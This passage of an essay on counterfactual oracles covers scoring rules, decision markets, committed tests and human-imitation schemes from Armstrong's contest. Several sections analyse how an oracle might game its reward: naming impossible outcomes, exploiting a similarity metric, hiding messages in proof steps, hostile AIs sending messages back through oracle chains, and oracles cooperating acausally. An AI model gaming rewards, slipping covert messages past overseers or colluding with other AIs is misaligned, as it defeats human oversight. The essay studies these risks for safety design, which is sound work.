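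If the gap can be the benefit of a good response, a small gap isn't always good. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with advanced cancer and wants to spare some of them the side effects. It builds a model of six-month survival and decides to treat only those with good prospects. Patients with fast-growing tumours have worse prospects, so they lose the treatment, even though their tumours respond better to radiotherapy.

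Suppose patients with slow-growing tumours have a 60% chance of surviving six months with or without radiotherapy, while those with fast-growing tumours have a 40% chance with it and 20% without. The model learned from a time when everyone got radiotherapy, so it predicts 60% and 40%. After the change, the hospital treats only the patients with slow-growing tumours, who don't benefit, and survival among the others halves to 20%. The model still ranks the two groups correctly, and the difference between them is larger than before. A hospital that checked only the ranking would conclude that the model was working well.

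In the same paper, van Amsterdam and colleagues prove a more general result about calibration. A model is calibrated if, for example, 30% of the patients to whom it assigns a 30% risk go on to have the event. Suppose a model is calibrated on past data, and doctors then treat everyone whose predicted risk is above some threshold. The model stays calibrated only if, for each type of patient, the treatment either is the same as before or makes no difference to the outcome. They conclude that a model which is calibrated both before and after doctors start using it is useless for deciding on treatment.

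If a counterfactual oracle's answer is right both when nobody reads it and when people do, reading it hasn't changed the expected outcome. A reader therefore can't use an answer to prevent what it describes and also have it stay accurate. This limit applies only to decisions meant to change the predicted outcome itself. A rain forecast is equally accurate whether or not people read it, and it is still useful because people can carry umbrellas to stay dry.

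Accuracy therefore can't show whether readers are responding well. The paper recommends giving some doctors, chosen at random, access to the model and comparing how their patients fare with how other doctors' patients fare. A counterfactual oracle already includes such a trial, so its owners can compare outcomes as well as measure the accuracy of the answers. If towns that read their flood forecasts suffer larger total costs than towns whose forecasts were erased, the readers' responses are doing harm, even if the forecasts look accurate.

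### Budget projections under current law

Every year, the American government publishes forecasts that assume no response. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) projects federal revenue and spending for the current year and the following ten, assuming that current tax and spending laws generally stay in place. Congress measures proposed legislation against these projections, called the baseline. In the latest edition, CBO (2026) projects that the annual deficit will grow from $1.9 trillion in 2026 to $3.1 trillion in 2036, and that federal debt will rise from 101% to 120% of GDP.

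CBO doesn't expect the laws to stay the same for ten years. The Congressional Research Service's *Projecting the Surplus* quotes CBO's explanation that the baseline is not "realistic", because tax and spending policies will change. *Current Services Estimates*, from the White House budget office (OMB), adds that a baseline can "warn of future problems if policy is not changed". The baseline reply to Heitzig uses the same reasoning. Congress uses the projection to decide what to do, even though it is never in the world the projection describes.

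Readers do misunderstand CBO's baseline. According to CBO (2011), its January 2001 baseline showed a total surplus of $5.6 trillion for 2002 to 2011. A year later, the figure for the same years had dropped by $4 trillion. According to a Senate Budget Committee bulletin, several senators whistled in amazement at what they called CBO's "error", and National Public Radio reported that the estimate had been wrong by $4 trillion. But CBO attributed about $2.4 trillion of the drop to laws that Congress itself had passed, leaving about $1.6 trillion that the senators could fairly have asked about.

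Reactions can also offset each other and so go unnoticed. CBO estimated that, between January 2025 and early 2026, one large act of Congress added $4.7 trillion to projected deficits, while higher tariffs removed $3.0 trillion. After smaller changes were included, the ten-year total was only $1.4 trillion, or 6%, higher, so someone who compared just the old and new totals would think little had happened.

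To judge its own record, CBO has to remove the effects of the responses. According to CBO's *Uncertainties in Projecting Budget Surpluses*, the staff adjust an old projection for the estimated effects of later laws before comparing it with what happened. The result depends on what they count as a response. For fiscal year 2025, when the government raised tariffs, CBO (2026) found that its June 2024 projection had underestimated revenue by 4% excluding customs duties and by 6% including them.

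A counterfactual oracle's answers can be checked more directly than CBO's forecasts. Nobody ever observes ten years of unchanged laws, so CBO must rely on its own estimates to check its forecasts. An oracle's designers can observe what happens after an erasure and score the answer against it.

CBO's baseline assumes that the laws don't change, whereas an oracle would predict what Congress does without seeing the oracle's answer. Suppose Congress would cut the 2036 deficit to $2.5 trillion anyway. The oracle's best answer is then $2.5 trillion, and a reader who mistook it for a current-law projection would underestimate the current-law deficit by $0.6 trillion. One could ask the oracle to assume unchanged laws too, but then the answer could be tested only in erasures where Congress happened to leave the laws alone, and those would be unusual years.

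The assumption of no response is also easier to define for laws than for people. In their 2020 paper, van Geloven and colleagues note that estimates of untreated risk fail if patients behave differently because they know that no treatment is available. They don't expect this to be a serious problem in medicine, but it may well be one for an oracle. The bank regulator, for example, sends in auditors after seeing a blank screen.

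Doctors and legislators also have much more information than the forecast alone. CBO breaks its projections down by source, so anyone can see that rising interest costs account for much of the growth in deficits. An oracle may give only a total, so its reader can't tell whether the cause is a swollen river or a weak dam. And a doctor who knows a patient's untreated risk can look up how much a statin reduces it, because researchers have tested statins in randomised trials. People would be most tempted to consult an oracle about unprecedented events, but a mayor whose town has never flooded has no record of what an evacuation would save.

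## Committing in advance to what happens if the answer is erased

A forecast of what happens if nobody responds can't show a mayor how much harm an evacuation would prevent. But people choose what they do after an answer is erased. If they commit beforehand to trying something in that case, the oracle will have to predict the result.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's medical question, whether a treatment will work, needs a promise of this kind. Suppose a hospital wants to know what share of next month's patients will recover on a new drug. It promises that if the answer is erased, a lottery will assign each patient to the new drug or another one, and it asks the oracle for the recovery rate on each. The doctors can know what the hospital asked because, as Wei Dai noted in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, people may see the question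 while they produce the outcome, provided the answer stays hidden.

The lottery keeps doctors' choices from distorting the comparison between the drugs. Suppose half the patients are severely ill. The new drug cures 50% of severe cases and 90% of mild ones, while the standard drug cures 30% and 80%. If doctors chose the drug themselves after an erasure, they might give the new one only to severe cases and the standard one to mild cases. The oracle's best answers would then be 50% for the new drug and 80% for the standard one, making the better drug look much worse. With a lottery, the best answers are 70% and 55%.

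In symbols, the oracle now reports E(F | E, a) for each treatment a, and the lottery makes this equal to E(F | E, do(a)). A doctor needs E(F | do(a), o), which is different if reading the answer changes something besides the choice of drug, but for most infections the difference is probably small.

### Asking which outcome is most likely

The hospital may want to know the likeliest result for one patient, and how likely it is. Armstrong and O'Rourke let the oracle name an outcome x and a probability o, and reward it with

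R = I_E · [g(o) + (I_x − o)g′(o)]

where I_x is 1 if x happens and 0 if it doesn't, and g is a convex function that also increases with o. Whichever outcome the oracle names, it does best by giving that outcome's true probability, because the score is proper. Its expected score after an erasure is then g(o). Since g is increasing, the oracle should name the outcome with the highest probability.

If g(o) = o² and a patient has a 50% chance of a full recovery, a 30% chance of a partial one and a 20% chance of no change, then naming full recovery has an expected score of 0.25, compared with 0.09 for partial recovery and 0.04 for no change.

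The ordinary quadratic score, −(I_x − o)², would fail here. It differs from the score above only by a term that depends only on the outcome. That term was harmless when the users chose the question, but now the oracle chooses which outcome it is scored on. An honest probability p earns −p(1 − p) on average, which is −0.25 for full recovery, −0.21 for partial recovery and −0.16 for no change. The oracle would therefore name the least likely outcome, or do even better by naming an impossible one and giving it a probability of zero, which earns a perfect score.

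### Choosing between research teams

Armstrong's example in *Contest* is a choice among a million AI safety projects. The users promise that if they don't see the answer, they will pick two project teams at random, fund both for a year and compare their work. They ask the oracle to predict which team would most consistently outperform a random rival.

The reward for naming an outcome can be adapted to this. The oracle names a team x and its probability o of beating a random rival. With W equal to 1 if A does better than B and 0 otherwise, the reward is

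R = I_E · I_(A = x) · (2Wo − o²)

so the oracle earns something only if the lottery happens to pick the team it named as A. If X would beat 80% of its rivals and Y would beat 65%, naming X is worth 0.64 when the lottery picks X, and naming Y is worth 0.42 when it picks Y. Both teams are equally likely to come up, so the oracle names X. (A commenter on *Contest* proposed a similar scheme with a penalty of minus infinity whenever the lottery picks something else. The penalty has to be finite, because otherwise every answer has the same expected score of minus infinity.)

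The criterion "most consistently" favors reliable teams over risky ones. A team with a one in ten chance of solving a major problem, and otherwise nothing to show, will lose most of its comparisons to a team that reliably does modest work. Users who would rather fund the first team can have judges rate each team's work on a scale and ask the oracle for the expected rating.

If a year's funding costs $200,000 per team, the promise costs $400,000 when it falls due. At an erasure probability of 1%, the expected cost per question is

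0.01 × $400,000 = $4,000

and some of that buys useful research. This is cheap for an oracle that already knows how to maximise its reward. Training one is another matter, because every training example still costs $400,000 however rare erasures are, and a hundred examples cost $40 million. Labelling only a small random fraction of cases, as Paul Christiano suggests in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, helps when there are many cases and each label is cheap. A year of research is an expensive label.

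The size of the list makes the problem worse. With a million teams, the lottery picks the named team as A once in a million erasures, or once in 100 million questions. It would be better to ask the oracle for a forecast for every team and score the two that the lottery allows someone to check. Each erasure would then yield two scores, and what the oracle learns about those teams may carry over to similar ones.

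### Why every option needs a chance

Suppose the donor's lottery includes only teams at famous universities. The oracle's forecasts for the other teams never affect its reward, so it has no reason to give one of them 5% rather than 95%. But the donor will read the whole list and fund the team with the highest forecast, which may well be a team outside the lottery.

Research on decision markets reached a similar conclusion. In these markets, which the economist Robin Hanson proposed in 1999, experts forecast the result of each possible action, the decision maker takes the action with the best forecast, and the forecasts for the other actions don't count. In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues describe a manager who wants to hire whichever of two developers is more likely to finish a project on time. The market's forecasts are 60% for developer A and 80% for developer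 B. An expert who thinks A's chance is 70%, and agrees about B, earns nothing by saying so, because the manager hires B and nobody finds out how A would have done. The expert can do better by also claiming that B's chance is below 70%. The manager then hires A, and the expert is rewarded for improving A's forecast.

Chen and colleagues prove that one can make honesty the only best forecast if and only if every action has some chance of being chosen. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) likewise notes that always taking the action with the best forecast can reward dishonesty whatever scoring rule one uses. A random choice isn't sufficient by itself, though. The score also needs a weight:

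S = s(P_a) / d_a

where a is the action taken, P_a is the forecast for it, s is a proper scoring rule and d_a is the probability with which the decision maker chose a. An unlikely action gets a large score to make up for its rarity. When one works out the expected score, d_a cancels, and the expert faces the same incentives as if someone tested every action.

The manager's case shows what the weight does. Let the expert's reward be the reduction in squared error, and let the dishonest expert put B at 69%. The expected rewards are:

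| How the manager hires and scores | Honest forecast | Dishonest forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Always the favourite, no weights | 0 | 0.0100 |
| The favourite 99% of the time, no weights | 0.0001 | 0.0098 |
| The favourite 99% of the time, with weights | 0.0100 | −0.0021 |

In the last row, the lie about B costs the expert money only when the manager hires B, which happens 1% of the time, but the weight makes that loss a hundred times as large.

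*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) compares the manager to an overworked teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. If some questions are more likely to be marked, students will neglect the rest. So the assistant has to give every question some chance of being marked and divide its mark by that chance.

Unlike these experts, a counterfactual oracle can't steer the users towards the option on which it expects the best score, because its answer is hidden when they choose what to test. If it gives a separate forecast for every option, honesty is still its best strategy even when the lottery's odds are uneven. But if it names a single option, its score needs to be weighted. Suppose team X would beat 80% of its rivals and has a 10% chance in the lottery, while team Y would beat 60% and has a 30% chance.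 Without weights, naming X is worth 0.1 × 0.64 = 0.064 and naming Y is worth 0.3 × 0.36 = 0.108, so the oracle names the worse team. Dividing each value by that team's chance in the lottery makes X worth 0.64 and Y worth 0.36, so the oracle names X.

The users are also better off than the manager in a decision market, who must sometimes hire the slower developer after reading a forecast that this developer is slower. Chen and colleagues admit that this is "simply not credible behavior". *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) adds that making such choices very rare leads to highly variable rewards and large worst-case losses, because the few payments made are enormous. The oracle's users choose at random only when they have no forecast, and after reading one they can always take the best option. The oracle's reward isn't money, so a large score can't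 bankrupt anyone, although rare and very large scores would make training erratic.

Chen and colleagues also describe a method without random choices, in which one expert gives a recommendation and receives a share of the profits. An oracle rewarded this way would have a stake in what people do after reading its answer, and erasure is meant to remove that incentive.

### Several questions in one erasure

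A hospital that asks about two drugs, or a donor who asks about every team, needs more than one answer at a time. Armstrong and O'Rourke's reward for several questions in one erasure is

R = I_E · [S(F₁, o₁) + S(F₂, o₂) + … + S(F_m, o_m)]

Each answer affects only its own term, so the oracle does best by getting each one right. The shared draw matters because the questions may be related. If the forecast for one drug were erased but doctors read the forecast for the other, the one they read could influence how they treated everyone.

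However, a single erasure obliges the users to keep their promises for every question at once, so twenty funding questions would cost $8 million. The teaching assistant's solution also works here. The users can draw one of the twenty questions at random and carry out only that test. This brings the expected cost back down to $4,000 for the whole batch, but the users then learn from only one test per erasure. Tests can also conflict. A patient can't receive both drugs as the only treatment, and two teams can't both hire the same researcher.

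### Would people keep the promise?

After an erasure, the donor owes $400,000 to two randomly chosen teams. One of them may look hopeless, and funding it would benefit the donor only by improving the oracle. If the oracle predicts that the donor will back out, its answers will reflect that.

The harm from a broken promise depends on how the oracle is scored. Suppose a project would succeed 60% of the time with funding, but the donor keeps the promise to fund it only half the time. If an unfunded project counts as a failure, the oracle's best answer is 30%. Scoring only funded projects raises the best answer to 60%, provided that the donor's reasons for backing out have nothing to do with the project's prospects. If the donor pays only the promising teams, the oracle's answers about the other teams are never scored.

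The simplest remedy is to give the money beforehand to a trustee or a machine that pays whoever the lottery picks. Commenters on *Contest* also suggested "erasure insurance". An insurer could cover the $400,000 for a little over $4,000 per question, so a small organisation could promise tests that it couldn't otherwise afford.

Another commenter suggests doing the test first. The proposal is for an oracle that ranks a million possible experiments. People carry out three chosen at random, and a panel of experts judges how much they learned from each. The experiments can take place before anyone switches on the oracle, as long as the results stay hidden from it. The oracle then doesn't have to predict whether people will go to the trouble of running them later. The same approach would work for a counterfactual oracle, although users would have to run the tests whether or not an erasure occurs.

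### Outcomes that are late, vague or dangerous

*Contest* requires the oracle to receive its reward by the end of the episode, so someone has to estimate any later outcome. If a hospital cares about survival after ten years but the episode lasts one, it might score the oracle on tumour size after a year. The oracle then predicts tumour size, and a drug that shrinks tumours without prolonging life will get an excellent forecast. One entry in the contest would judge an arms agreement by how much it shifts the median estimate on Metaculus, a forecasting website. That has the same weakness, since the oracle is predicting what forecasters will believe. A ten-year episode would let the hospital score the oracle on survival itself, but users would have to go ten years without asking the question again.

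Using old experiments can sometimes avoid the wait for results. Another entry uses records of 100 mice with cancer that received various treatments five years ago. The oracle writes a program that predicts how long a mouse will live from a description of its cancer and treatment. If the answer is erased, a machine runs the program on the 100 cases. Shorter programs score better, so that the oracle can't submit a copy of itself. Nobody has to keep a promise or wait, but the oracle must not have seen the records, and they cover only treatments that somebody has already tried.

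Questions about vague outcomes can still be scored if people judge the outcomes. Armstrong and O'Rourke want fully specified questions because a machine has to do the scoring, and no simple machine can tell which of two teams did better research. But people can judge the research without seeing the oracle's answer, and the machine then only has to compare their verdict with that answer. The oracle will predict the verdict, including any mistakes the judges make. A commenter objected to a similar proposal that it would favour apparent insight over actual insight, and Armstrong's contest produced no solution to that. The judges never see anything a counterfactual oracle has written, so it can't flatter them, but it may recommend a team that is good at flattering them.

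Precise questions can also miss what people want to know. A former participant in a forecasting tournament recalled a question about whether two countries would sign a peace treaty. They signed one, and it broke down two days later. Most forecasters had been thinking about lasting peace and got the question wrong. But a correct forecast of the signing would have been little use to anyone who wanted to know whether the war was over.

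Some tests are too dangerous to promise. If each question carries a 1% chance that users must carry out a test, there is a 63% chance that they will have to do it at least once in 100 questions. They can leave out any option they wouldn't be willing to try. In one contest entry, on predicting how a target would respond to a hacking attempt, people write the candidate messages themselves and avoid any that could do serious harm. The oracle has no incentive to be right about excluded options, so users can't rely on it to tell them whether an option is too dangerous to try. They can instead promise a smaller test, on mice or in a sealed laboratory, and work out for themselves what it implies about the full-scale test.

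A dangerous test can also destroy the machine that scores the oracle. If an experiment has a 5% chance of blowing up the building that houses the machine, the oracle is rewarded only when there is no explosion, so it scores best by putting the chance of an explosion at zero. A commenter proposed giving the oracle, straight after the erasure, the score it would deserve if the disaster happened, and correcting this later if the machine survives. Another replied that this might work for an oracle that directly valued its reward, but that a trained oracle would still learn to predict safety, because only oracles whose buildings didn't blow up survive to learn anything. Keeping the scoring machine somewhere else is enough for a laboratory explosion, but not for a disaster that reaches everywhere.

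### When being named changes an option's prospects

The forecast covers the effect of the money on a team, but not the effect of the fame that comes from being picked by the oracle. After an erasure, a team gets the money by winning a lottery, whereas a team funded because people read the answer is known as the one an oracle picked out of a million others. Other donors may then rush to support it, or its best researchers may get offers from elsewhere.

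Keeping the answer secret is sometimes enough to keep the forecast useful. In one of Armstrong's sample questions, about which company's shares will rise most, the programmer plans to invest "discreetly". A donor could fund the team the oracle names alongside a few random ones, without revealing which one it named. If the name has to be public, the forecast is still a good guide as long as the announcement doesn't change which team is best.

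The users could also have a machine publish a name whether or not the answer is erased. After an erasure it would publish the team that won the lottery, and otherwise it would publish the oracle's first choice. Everyone would know that one name in a hundred is random, but nobody would learn which until the year was over, so people would react to a name in the same way in both cases. (A contest entry about delayed warnings keeps erasures secret until the end of the episode for a similar reason.) Suppose X would beat 80% of its rivals if nobody announced its name and 85% if somebody did, while Y, which few donors have heard of, would go from 65% to 90%. The oracle would favour X if the lottery were silent and Y if it were public. Y is the better choice for a donor who has to publish the decision.

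The oracle still has nothing to gain from manipulation, because the name that people see after an erasure doesn't depend on anything it wrote. But the machine can publish only the name, since the lottery doesn't test how people would react to the forecasts themselves. The lottery also has to announce every option from time to time. With ten teams and a 1% erasure rate, it announces each team about once in a thousand questions.

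## Asking for work that people would have produced

A promised test shows how a drug or a research team would do if nobody had read the oracle's forecast, so it can mislead users when reading the forecast changes the result. Users can avoid this problem by asking for something equally valuable in any world, such as a proof. A valid proof from the erasure world is still valid in the actual world, whereas a news report may no longer be true because people who read it can act on it.

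Heitzig objects that a counterfactual answer describes the wrong world if the outcome depends on what the reader comes to believe. A proof's validity doesn't depend on what the reader believes, and anyone can check it without knowing which world it came from. But the only way to check a newspaper from next month is to wait, and by then its readers may have changed what happens.

### Predicting what a person would say

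The idea of asking an AI for what people would have produced is older than Armstrong's contest. Christiano described a version of it in Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop*. A random draw selects, say, 0.001% of a system's decisions for a person to judge, and the system can't predict which ones. For every decision, it predicts what the person would say if consulted and acts on that prediction.

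A system that makes a million decisions a day would then need only ten human judgements a day. The person could spend an hour on each, even if the system has to act within a second. Christiano argued that if the predictor is very good, the system will fail only when the prediction is wrong or when the person would have made the same mistake. The Future of Life Institute's *Counterfactual Human Oversight* records a recommended grant of $50,000 for Christiano to study the approach.

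Wei Dai explained in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* that asking for work people would have produced is a way of applying a counterfactual oracle to human imitation. When an erasure hides the oracle's prediction, a person does the work, and a machine compares the prediction with what the person produced.

Dai's first entry in *Contest* applied this to research. Users ask the oracle to predict the best posts on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI alignment research, during a future period. After an erasure, researchers write their posts as usual, and a machine scores the oracle by how closely its predictions resemble the posts that received the most votes. If there is no erasure, researchers can read the predicted posts right away. Dai expected this to be safe because the posts would be similar to what people would have written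 anyway. One danger is that the oracle could exploit a flaw in the program that measures similarity, in which case Dai would use a simpler measure.

Scoring an oracle's design by its similarity to what people would have produced may also reward a useless blend of possible designs. Suppose engineers are equally likely to design a bridge with two long spans and thick cables or one with five short spans and thin cables. A design with two long spans and thin cables would match one of the two features whichever bridge they chose. On average, it would score as well as a copy of either of the engineers' designs, but it would fall down. Averaging is less of a problem when predicting a share price, because an expected price of 60 is useful even if the price is equally likely to be 40 or 80.

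One remedy is for the oracle to give a probability for each possible text and for users to read one drawn at random from that distribution. Another contest entry proposed such a distribution. A proper scoring rule would reward the oracle for giving each bridge a 50% chance and the blend almost none, so users would nearly always see a design that somebody would have produced.

### Messages, newspapers and committees

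The commenter cousin_it proposed a more open-ended request. Users promise that if the oracle stays silent, they will spend a week watching what happens and then write the most useful message they can to their past selves. The oracle predicts that message. The message could be about scientific papers, disasters or anything else the users think would have helped.

No information travels back in time, though, so the message can contain only what the oracle can work out today. cousin_it mentioned lottery numbers as a possible topic, but an oracle that can't predict the lottery would have to guess them, and its numbers would be no more likely to win than any others. Predicted research has the same limitation. If a predicted article reports that a drug cured 70% of mice, that figure is the oracle's guess about an experiment nobody has run, even though it looks like a measurement.

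Dai generalised the forum idea in an entry called "Plagiarize the future", which asks for articles from future newspapers, journals, magazines or websites. Users could use these to prepare for disasters, speed up research or make money. A related entry asks for the transcript of a coming debate. A candidate uses it to prepare, the users ask for a new transcript, and they repeat this until the candidate consistently wins. Each transcript describes the debate that would happen if the candidate stopped preparing at that point. Further preparation makes the earlier transcripts inaccurate, but they are still useful as practice.

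Another of Dai's entries proposes asking the oracle what a committee of people would recommend doing next, and then doing it. The committee could first have the oracle predict the consequences of several actions, and then ask what its members would recommend if they knew those predictions. If the oracle's answer about an action's consequences is erased, somebody has to carry out that action. If its answer to the final question is erased, the members read the earlier predictions and decide for themselves. Dai noted that this would in effect be a kind of quantilizer, which is a system that chooses at random from a set of highly rated actions instead of always taking the one with the highest rating. Dai also compared the entry to cousin_it's, since a message to one's past self could recommend an action too. However, a person would read cousin_it's message before anything happened.

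### Hubinger's recursive scheme

Human imitation normally gives answers at a human level. Hubinger wanted to go further. After an erasure, a person answers the question with help from the oracle on smaller questions, and a machine compares the person's answer with the hidden one. The oracle thus learns to match a person who has an oracle to help. In symbols, the loss on a question Q is

L = d(H(Q | M), M(Q))

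where M(Q) is the oracle's answer, H(Q | M) is the person's answer with the oracle's help, and d measures how different the two are. Someone asked whether a bridge is safe could ask the oracle about its cables and foundations, and the oracle would learn to do the combined job.

This puts a reader back into the erasure world, because the person usually sees the answers to the smaller questions. Dai worried that the oracle would shape those answers to make the person's final answer easier to predict. Another commenter described an extreme case of a self-confirming prediction, in which every answer is a convincing argument for repeating that same argument. Whoever reads it writes it down, so the oracle's prediction matches the person's answer, and the loss is zero at every level that has a level below it.

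Hubinger considered rewarding the oracle only if all the smaller answers are erased too. Dai replied that people would then have to do all the work themselves. If each question leads to ten smaller ones, there are a million questions at the sixth level down. Hubinger also suggested subtracting the average loss on the other erased questions, so that the oracle couldn't gain by making all of them easier. But this term doesn't depend on the answer to the current question, so it would make no difference to gradient descent, as Hubinger admitted.

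Christiano thought the whole discussion relied on the wrong kind of argument, because it assumed that a system that seeks reward won't manipulate anyone if manipulation doesn't increase the reward. He wanted to know which systems training can produce and which of them it will select. The same criticism applies to the proof that a counterfactual oracle's best answer is E(F | E).

### The 2020 result

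Armstrong announced the winners in June 2020 in *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!*. Dai won the $350 prize for the best question to a counterfactual oracle. Armstrong thought the best suggestions used the oracle to speed up difficult human work by finding out "what humans would have achieved had they done the work", and that Dai's were the most useful of these. Hubinger and Christiano each received $50, for the recursive scheme and the criticism of it. cousin_it received $150 for finding that the use of several oracles could let a hostile AI send messages backwards from one oracle to the next.

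The result partly answers Armstrong's original worry that a counterfactual answer might mean nothing to its readers. People can use a good piece of work even if nobody in their own world would ever have produced it, though how much they can use depends on what they ask for.

### What readers can carry over

A mathematical proof is just as valid when people read it as when it is erased. One contest entry asks the oracle to prove an important theorem, with a reward of 1 if a theorem-proving program accepts the proof and 0 otherwise. Users could choose the program at random from several to make it harder to exploit a bug. The proof doesn't have to resemble anything a person would write, so it can go beyond human ability. Erasure is hardly needed here, because a machine can check the proof, reward the oracle and shut it down before anybody reads the proof. The reader still has to check that the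 formal statement is the theorem they wanted.

Arguments also carry over, but they are harder to check. A reader can follow the reasoning and look up facts that are already known. If a step rests on an experiment that people would have done during the episode, someone has to do that experiment now to check it. A confident title doesn't help the reader judge the argument. *Conditioning Predictive Models* reports that when GPT-3.5 was asked to continue a paper called "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it wrote that there was no single solution. When the name of a research organisation was added to the title, it produced a text that claimed to present a full solution.

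A predicted design will work the same way in both worlds because they have the same laws of nature. A battery, for example, will hold the same charge, and an engineer can build one and test it. But the engineers in the erasure world would have chosen its materials to suit the prices they expected to pay. If ten thousand manufacturers read the design and order the same metal, the metal's price will rise and the battery will cost more than those engineers expected.

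Advice is less reliable, because its authors would have written it in a world where nobody had read the prediction. Suppose the best post of next month would say that nobody is studying a certain problem and that a small team should start. If forty teams read the prediction today and follow the advice, the problem will soon be crowded. The advice may also come too early, since it would have been written for readers at the end of the month, who might already have tried the obvious solutions. Today's readers haven't, so they may need to do something simpler first. Before following a recommendation, they should check whether what it assumes about everyone else is still true.

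Of the kinds of work an oracle could be asked for, news is the least likely to stay accurate once people read it. Reports of eclipses and of events before the random draw stay accurate, but a report of next month's share prices begins to go wrong when investors trade on it.

Armstrong and O'Rourke let users question another oracle as soon as the previous one has shut down without an erasure, so a research team could build on each batch of predicted work. If the team needs five days to absorb a month of predicted work, it could ask on the sixth day what it would write over the following month, now that it has read the first batch. At that rate, it could take in about six months of work in one month. In practice it would gain less, because the oracle can only guess the results of experiments, and its mistakes would carry over into the next batch.

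Work that imitates people also can't be much better than what those people would have produced. A commenter on *Contest* made this point about asking for the essay an expert would write on coffee and the economy. The limit matters more as AI improves. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) compares AI agents with 28 experienced human researchers, each of whom had up to eight hours to develop an idea for correcting faults such as deception in AI models. It reports that, on average, the agents overtook the best human ideas after six hours of repeated improvement. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the people had only one attempt. But an oracle that perfectly predicted the researchers' ideas would have produced weaker methods than the agents did, however capable it was.

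### Disasters that never make the news

Dai warned that predicted newspapers could give "a false sense of security". As with the laboratory explosion, the oracle isn't rewarded for predicting a disaster that would destroy its scoring machine. The newspaper would leave out such a disaster whether its chance was 0.1% or 60%, so the omission is no evidence about how likely the disaster is.

Even a disaster that leaves the machine intact may be missing from the newspaper the oracle predicts. If there is a 30% chance of a flood, the single newspaper most similar to what people will print probably doesn't report one. Users would do better to ask for the probability directly, or to read many newspapers drawn at random from the oracle's distribution. About 30 out of 100 would report a flood.

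Dai noticed that the oracle might still give a partial warning of an attack on itself, since it can predict attacks that fail. Suppose there is a 20% chance of an attack, and 90% of attacks would destroy the scoring machine. The machine survives in 82% of cases, including the 2% in which an attack fails. The oracle would therefore put the chance of a failed attack at 2/82, or about 2.4%. Users who took this for the total risk of an attack would underestimate that risk by a factor of about eight and miss that most attacks succeed.

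### Texts with a hostile author

A commenter asked Dai what would happen if another AI wrote some of the predicted forum posts to manipulate their readers. An accurate oracle would reproduce those posts even with no hostile aim of its own. Dai suggested having the oracle predict posts on a private forum used only by a safety team. This would keep out most outsiders, but not an AI that had already taken control of the team's computers.

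Asking for unusually good work increases the risk that the predicted work comes from an AI. *Conditioning Predictive Models* compares this to chess. In 1990, the player behind an exceptionally strong game was probably a human champion, but by 2022 it was almost certainly a machine. Suppose AI systems write 1% of all posts, and one in 50 of their posts is exceptional, compared with one in 10,000 human posts. An exceptional post would then have about a two in three chance of being written by an AI. The article concludes that, without a remedy, such predictions are safe only if the future was already going to be safe.

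Dai's request is less prone to this problem than a request for a complete solution, because it asks what people would write in an ordinary month with an erasure. Such text wouldn't need an extraordinary event to explain it. But choosing the posts with the most votes would favour an AI that was good at winning them.

Several oracles can extend the danger over a longer period. Suppose people consult a one-week oracle every few days. After one answer is erased, they keep reading the others and may pass on what they learn in their own messages. A hostile AI that appears a year from now could then influence a text people read today, through a chain of predictions that each reach only a week ahead. Dai pointed out that the AI would have to give something up in its own world to gain influence in a world where the erasure hadn't happened. Some theories of rational choice recommend such a sacrifice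 and others don't, so nobody can rely on the AI to refuse.

cousin_it at first concluded that people shouldn't use oracles with long answers at all, and then accepted a milder remedy. Whenever an erasure hides the answer of an oracle that predicts N days ahead, everyone stops using oracles for N days, and erasure insurance pays for the lost service. The people who write the predicted text will then have read no other oracle's answer in the meantime, which breaks the chain. The pause also stops people from asking the same question again. It doesn't help if the hostile AI appears within those N days. If the chance of that is 1% a year, a one-week oracle faces a risk of about 0.02%, while a chain that covers the whole year brings the risk back to 1%.

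In a later analysis, Armstrong argued that such a chain could make a hostile AI arrive sooner but couldn't create one that would never otherwise have existed. Armstrong suggested short prediction periods, a shared erasure for all oracles whose periods overlap, or a date beyond which no oracle may predict, since one break in the chain is enough to protect everything before it. All of these require the oracles' owners to cooperate. Armstrong later withdrew part of the reassurance in *hyperrationality and acausal trade break oracles*, warning that oracles which can reason about one another might cooperate to create a hostile AI that rewards them all. Whether they would depends on how they make decisions and what precautions their users take.

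### Imperfect imitations and filtered answers

An oracle that can't predict people exactly has to approximate them. Christiano expected a weak predictor to make mistakes that a human supervisor would have caught, but not to have different preferences from the supervisor. Dai was less confident, and worried that the approximation might behave like a person with non-human values.

The disagreement is about what kind of mistakes to expect. Suppose an oracle correctly predicts 99% of a committee's 500 recommendations and gets five wrong. Those five mistakes might do little harm if they are unrelated, but could do a great deal if each weakens a safeguard, and the accuracy score would be the same either way. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) proves the first finite error bounds for an agent that acts in general environments, without assuming that the environment resets after a mistake.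 A small bound would make harmful imitations rarer, but a few errors could still matter if people act on every recommendation.

Users could also filter what they read. A contest entry proposes sampling 100 predicted messages and releasing only a summary that no single message can influence much. The proposal uses differential privacy, a method for answering questions about a database without revealing anyone's record. If replacing one message can change the probability of any summary by at most 1%, ten hostile messages can raise that probability by at most about 10%, for example from 5% to 5.5%.

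Dai replied that such a filter would rule out many desirable uses, including all of Dai's own entries. If only one of the 100 messages contains a brilliant proof, the filter can't release it, because replacing that message would remove the proof from the sample. The filter would block a single dangerous text for the same reason. A count of how many messages sound panicked could get through and might be a useful alarm, but it is a poor substitute for a month of research.

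A mathematical proof can be useful to people who never read it. A machine could check the proof and tell them only that it is valid, so they would learn that the theorem is true without seeing anything the oracle wrote. This would also keep a correct proof from passing them a message hidden in unnecessary steps, a danger that a commenter on *Contest* pointed out. Advice can't be handled this way, because its readers need the reasons to judge whether it still applies to them.

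## Answers that allow for being read

A proof stays valid whoever reads it, but a founder can't get a proof of how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors will read the answer too, and she wants to know what will happen once they have. Three designs are meant to answer that question. With all three, there might be several different answers, each of which would come true once people read it, a problem that erasure avoids.

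### Several answers that would all come true

Let B be the event in question and A everything the oracle knows about it. An oracle that allows for its readers has to announce a probability p for which

P(B | A, answer = p) = p

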